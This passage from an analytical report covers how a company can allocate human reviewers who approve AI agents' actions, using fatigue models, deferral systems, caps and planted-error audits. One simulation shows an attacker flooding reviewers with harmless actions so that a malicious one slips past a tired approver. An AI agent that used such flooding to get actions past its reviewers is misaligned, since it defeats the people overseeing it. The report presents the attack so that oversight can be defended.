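| Routine actions added | Actions reviewed | Detection rate | Expected harm under review | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 78% | $1,000 | $780 |
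| 50 | 60 | 68% | $1,050 | $714 |
| 100 | 110 | 58% | $1,100 | $638 |

Adding the first routine action lowers the reviewer's detection rate from 78% to 77.8%. The reviewer then misses another $2 of expected harm among the important actions, while reviewing the added action catches only about 78 cents. An added action would need an expected harm of about $2.60 to be worth including, and once the reviewer has 60 actions, the next one would need about $3.10.

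The average detection rate doesn't show this effect. If all the actions were equally harmful, a reviewer with 150 actions would still catch half of the errors, but one more action would add only a fifth of its expected harm to the total caught. That total would peak at 200 actions and then fall. For the same reason, similar reviewers should have similar loads. Two people who review 100 actions each would catch 60% of the errors, compared with 55% if one reviewed 150 and the other 50.

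In the formula, a heavier load lowers detection for every action, as it might if reviewers have to divide a fixed time among more cases. If reviewers instead tire during a session, each review lowers detection only in later reviews. Suppose the detection rate is 0.8 minus 0.002 for each place in the queue. Reviewing only the ten important actions would then avoid $789 of loss. Adding 50 routine actions after them would raise this to $825, but putting the 50 first would lower it to $726. A company can therefore avoid much of the harm from fatigue by reviewing important actions early, unless they arrive late and cannot wait.

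In the example company, each of the four reviewers handles payments with an expected harm of $2,500 and refunds with an expected harm of $300. Adding one more average refund is worthwhile unless it lowers detection across this work by more than 0.15 percentage points. If detection fell by 3.73% an hour, as citations did among the food inspectors, a three-minute refund review would cost at most about $3.20 in later misses, so it would still be worth doing, but by a small margin.

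The company could also assign two reviewers to all the payments and the other two to all the refunds. Each payment reviewer would then see 25 actions a day instead of about 62. If every action reviewed lowers a person's detection rate by 0.1 percentage points, whatever its length, detection would rise by 3.75 points on payments and fall by the same amount on refunds, for a net gain of $330 a day. But each payment reviewer would see only one wrong payment every two days, so the prevalence effect could cancel part of the gain.

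### Models that account for fatigue

The author of *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a tiring reviewer who checks coding agents' actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

The simulation used the 125 hand-labelled actions described earlier and varied the share that the guard escalated.

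| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was less safe than escalating about two thirds of them. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as the author acknowledges, and is not evidence about real reviewers. The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because about two thirds of the test actions were dangerous. In this model, each review worsens only the reviews after it, so giving a reviewer more actions would do no harm if the reviewer could check the riskiest first. At an approval gate, though, reviewers have to take actions roughly as they arrive.

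In the same simulation, an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With reviewer capacity set at 25 reviews, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped the attack every time until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, the maximum the model allows. Escalating less delays such an attack but does not prevent it, so a company also needs to limit how many requests one source can send.

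*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate model, FALCON, which decides case by case whether the reviewer is still fresh enough to help. Ordinary learning to defer treats each case separately, but each case sent to a person changes how well that person will judge later ones. FALCON therefore treats a session as a sequence of linked decisions. It bases each decision on the current case and the *workload*, the number of cases the person has already judged in the session.

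The person's accuracy follows a curve with two phases:

during warm-up: accuracy = *w*₀ + (*w*_peak − *w*₀) × (*ρ* / *ρ*_peak)²

afterwards: accuracy = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + e^(*k*(*ρ* − *ρ*_mid)))

Here *ρ* is the workload, *ρ*_peak is the workload at which accuracy is highest, and *ρ*_mid is the workload at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak *w*_peak to its lowest level *w*_base. *w*₀ is the starting accuracy, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. With one of Zhang and colleagues' example sets of values, a person in a 200-case session starts at 80% accuracy and reaches 95% after five cases. Accuracy is still about 94% after 50 cases, but drops to 73% after 100 and to about 50% after 150.

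FALCON learns by trial and reward, earning a point for each correct decision. The user sets the minimum and maximum share of cases that go to the human reviewer, such as 55% and 65%. If FALCON sends more than the maximum, training raises a penalty on each case sent, and if it sends less than the minimum, training raises a reward for sending more. The penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, like the one on reviewer minutes, but it applies to cases.

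Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs sorted by emotion. They compared it with four methods that assume people never tire. The scores below are percentages of correct decisions, averaged over every division of work from all human to all AI.

| Test | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0 | 71.0 |
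| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Everyday objects, little fatigue | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Everyday objects, normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Everyday objects, rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

In the last three rows, the methods were trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern. FALCON's advantage grew from 0.8 points with little fatigue to 5.0 with rapid fatigue, so a company whose reviewers hardly tire would gain little from it.

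These tests simulated all of the human experts, using the kind of fatigue curve that FALCON was built to handle. The simulated experts made errors at random regardless of the image's difficulty, every case tired them equally, and they never recovered during a session. FALCON also did best when Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 cases. But the much larger English screening study found no significant fall over 200 cases, so real reviewers may not follow that curve either.

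*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) does not assume a particular curve for how an expert's accuracy changes over a session. One version of the system learns a separate deferral rule for each place in the session. Another carries forward a summary of recent cases, including whether the expert was right on the last case with a known result, so it can react if someone has an unusually bad morning or improves after lunch.

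Mou and colleagues first tested both versions on simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people labelling photographs. Compared with a system that ignored time, the version with a memory raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for one person, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The method also did better on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. In the X-ray test, the researchers exaggerated the experts' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

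Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. In the photograph test, removing all feedback on whether the expert was right made the result at most 0.36 points worse. If the example company knew that its reviewers reliably got worse after three o'clock, it could get much of the gain by escalating fewer refunds then, without any learning system. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But feedback comes only from cases the expert judges, so a system that has nearly stopped sending cases to an expert cannot detect when that expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

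### Caps, breaks and rotation

A daily cap is much simpler than either system. The best-known example is the US limit for cytology screeners, who examine slides of cells for signs of cancer. Federal rules, published in the eCFR, allow a screener at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which leaves 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50, and slides examined at a second laboratory count towards the same limit.

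Under the rules, 100 slides is an absolute maximum and must not serve as a performance target. A supervisor sets a lower limit for any screener whose results call for one, and reassesses it at least every six months. Part of the evidence comes from rescreening. Before reporting results, the laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the gynecologic cases that screeners judged negative, including some chosen at random and some from higher-risk patients. Proposed revisions from New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) would set a stricter cap of 80 gynecologic slides.

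Some evidence supports a cap of this size. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed individual screeners who used an automated imaging system, and found that accuracy fell significantly when their workload rose above 100 slides. In a separate article, Elsheikh describes a review of studies that compared this system with manual screening. Below 60 slides a day, workload did not affect accuracy. Between 60 and 103 slides, the imaging system consistently helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, the abnormalities most likely to become cancer, but this benefit disappeared above 103 slides.

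No comparable figure exists for agent actions, and 100 a day would not be a sensible default for refunds or payments. The company can copy the method by starting with a cautious limit, rechecking a sample of approvals, and adjusting each person's limit twice a year. It should also weight actions by the work they involve. The US rules count some small slide preparations as half a slide, and the company could likewise count a payment that takes 12 minutes to review as four refunds.

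The evidence for compulsory breaks is weaker. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. If the company's reviewers rested for ten minutes of every hour, it would lose 200 minutes of review a day, which would otherwise prevent $280 in losses. The breaks would make up for this if they raised the detection rate by about 2.6 percentage points. A gain of that size is plausible for people watching an agent live, but less certain for people who already set their own pace.

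Yu and colleagues found that GitHub reviewers approved more of AI agents' code as they gained experience, and recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of it. Moving a reviewer from one agent to another might not be enough, because in their data, approval rates among people who reviewed several agents rose by 9 to 10 points for each of the three agents with the most data. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between different tasks, or having them sometimes work without AI, which also maintains the skills they need to judge the AI's work. Neither group tested rotation. Rotation could make review worse if the new reviewers know less, since expert programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did.

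### Fewer decisions and second readers

A company can also reduce reviewers' work by asking them for fewer decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all of its changes together. The reviewer then reads the context only once and may notice a mismatch that isn't visible in any single change. But one careless click can approve the whole batch. The expected harm of a batch of 20 refunds is the total for all 20, and the company should allow enough review time to reflect that total. Reviewers should also be able to reject one refund without rejecting the others, or they may approve a bad one to avoid delaying the rest.

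Reviewing an agent's plan can avoid more harm per minute than reviewing every step. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 40-step task has an expected harm of $100, half from a bad plan and half from mistakes in carrying it out. Checking every step takes 40 minutes and catches 60% of both kinds of error, which avoids $1.50 of harm a minute. Checking the plan takes eight minutes and catches 70% of the planning errors, which avoids about $4.40 a minute. Users seem to engage with plans, since they reject them far more often than single actions.

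However, an agent with a good plan can still take bad steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Plan approval is therefore safest when software compares each step with the approved plan and escalates any departure, such as a payment to a supplier the plan did not mention.

The company's plan has so far allowed only one review per action, but a second review sometimes avoids more loss per minute than anything else on the list. After one review, a payment to a new payee still has an expected harm of $80, because the reviewer misses 40% of errors. If a second person independently caught 60% of the remaining errors, the second review would avoid $48 of loss in 12 minutes, or $4 a minute, compared with $1.40 for an average refund review. Without a risk score for refunds, the company should therefore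 have two people check every payment and review no refunds, which would avoid $8,400 a day instead of $6,840. With the risk score, reviewing the 200 riskiest refunds avoids $5.60 a minute and should still come before second reviews of payments.

Two readers are rarely independent, because a convincing forgery can fool both. A second reading is still more useful than an average refund review if it catches at least 21% of the errors that the first reader missed. The evidence on whether it would is mixed. Breast screening relies on second readers, but in the laboratory, searching in pairs did not help people find rare targets. The company should hide the first reader's verdict from the second. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people tend to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before making their own, and a colleague's approval could have the same effect.

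### Planted errors

Every calculation above depends on the detection rate, which a company cannot learn from its reviewers' decisions alone because it doesn't know which errors they missed. It can measure the rate by planting errors. Software adds a wrong refund to the queue, records whether the reviewer stops it, and cancels the refund if the reviewer approves it. Airports do the same with *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of weapons and other banned items into X-ray images of real bags.

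The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% margin of error of about:

2 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) / number planted)

For a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, a test with 25 planted errors has a margin of error of 18 percentage points. With 100 the margin is 9 points, and with 400 it is 4.5. About 100 are enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, but not to detect a small decline. Reviewing 100 planted refunds takes 300 minutes, which is one person's whole day, and costs $420 at $1.40 a minute. Reviewing 100 planted payments takes 1,200 minutes and costs $1,680. At five planted refunds a day, measuring one reviewer to within 9 points takes 20 working days.

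*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over many planted images before judging an individual, and drawing them from a large collection that represents the real threats. The mix of easy and hard cases also affects the result. If reviewers catch 90% of crude forgeries and 50% of subtle ones, the company can get almost any result between those figures by changing the mix. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using some cases from past work. People first establish the right answers with plenty of time and resources, and the company then compares them with what reviewers decide under their normal load. These tests are more realistic than invented errors, but they leave out any error that the careful examination missed.

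Planting errors also makes errors more common in the queue, which may help reviewers notice the real ones. The benefit depends on where the company plants them. Reviewing five planted payments a day would take 60 minutes, displacing 20 refund reviews worth $84. The planted payments would raise the share of wrong payments in the queue from 2% to 11%, and would cover the $84 loss if reviewers' detection rate on real payments rose by 0.84 percentage points. Twenty planted refunds would take the same time, but the detection rate on refunds would have to rise by almost 8 points to cover the loss.

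Neither gain is certain, and practice on frequent targets also increased false alarms in the laboratory. If rejecting a correct payment costs $150, each extra percentage point of false rejections on payments costs the company about $74 a day. The company should therefore track how often reviewers reject correct payments as well as how many planted bad ones they catch.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is too little evidence for retraining, because a reviewer who catches 70% of errors will miss three in a row about twice in every 100 planted errors. A short break takes little time, so the company could offer one after two or three misses and wait for a larger sample before doing anything more. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse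 the data to judge staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may focus on spotting the planted cases, or reject anything doubtful, and their catch rate on planted errors would then no longer show how well they review ordinary cases.

### Signs that an allocation is failing

Ordinary records can show a problem sooner than planted errors, which take weeks to produce a result. Each sign below also has a harmless explanation, so it should prompt a check rather than a conclusion.

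| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs of approvals | The agents have improved | A second person rechecks some of the approvals |
| Shorter reviews at the same approval rate | Reviewers have become more skilled | Detection of planted errors, before and after |
| A growing backlog | A temporary rush | The age of the oldest case, and whether the backlog clears overnight |
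| Losses among unreviewed actions | Bad luck with a few large cases | A random audit of that kind of action |

The fewer errors there are to find, the longer a run of approvals must be before it is suspicious. If 3% of refunds are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of those, they should stop about one refund in 48. A careful reviewer would approve 100 refunds in a row about 12% of the time, but 200 in a row only 1.4% of the time. The company could recheck a reviewer's work after 200 straight approvals. Yu and colleagues recommend such checks, along with a display that shows reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside the defects that later appeared in code they approved.

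Review times are easy to misread. Mammogram readers, for example, sped up during a session without a measurable loss of detection. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also checking whether reviews get longer as the agent's work gets more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on both a $200 payment and a $50,000 one has probably stopped adjusting to the risk, even if the average time looks normal.

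A steady backlog can be misleading too, because reviewers who feel rushed may keep the queue short by checking less. The company should look at the backlog and review times together. If the number of escalations rises by a third while the backlog stays the same and nobody works longer hours, the average review must have become shorter.

Losses among unreviewed actions can reveal a bad allocation even when every reviewer is working well. The company can compare what its random audits find with the price of a reviewer minute. If audits show that refunds to gift cards have an expected harm of $12 each, reviewing them would avoid $2.80 of loss a minute, twice the average for the refunds it reviews now. It should then move existing reviewing time to gift-card refunds.
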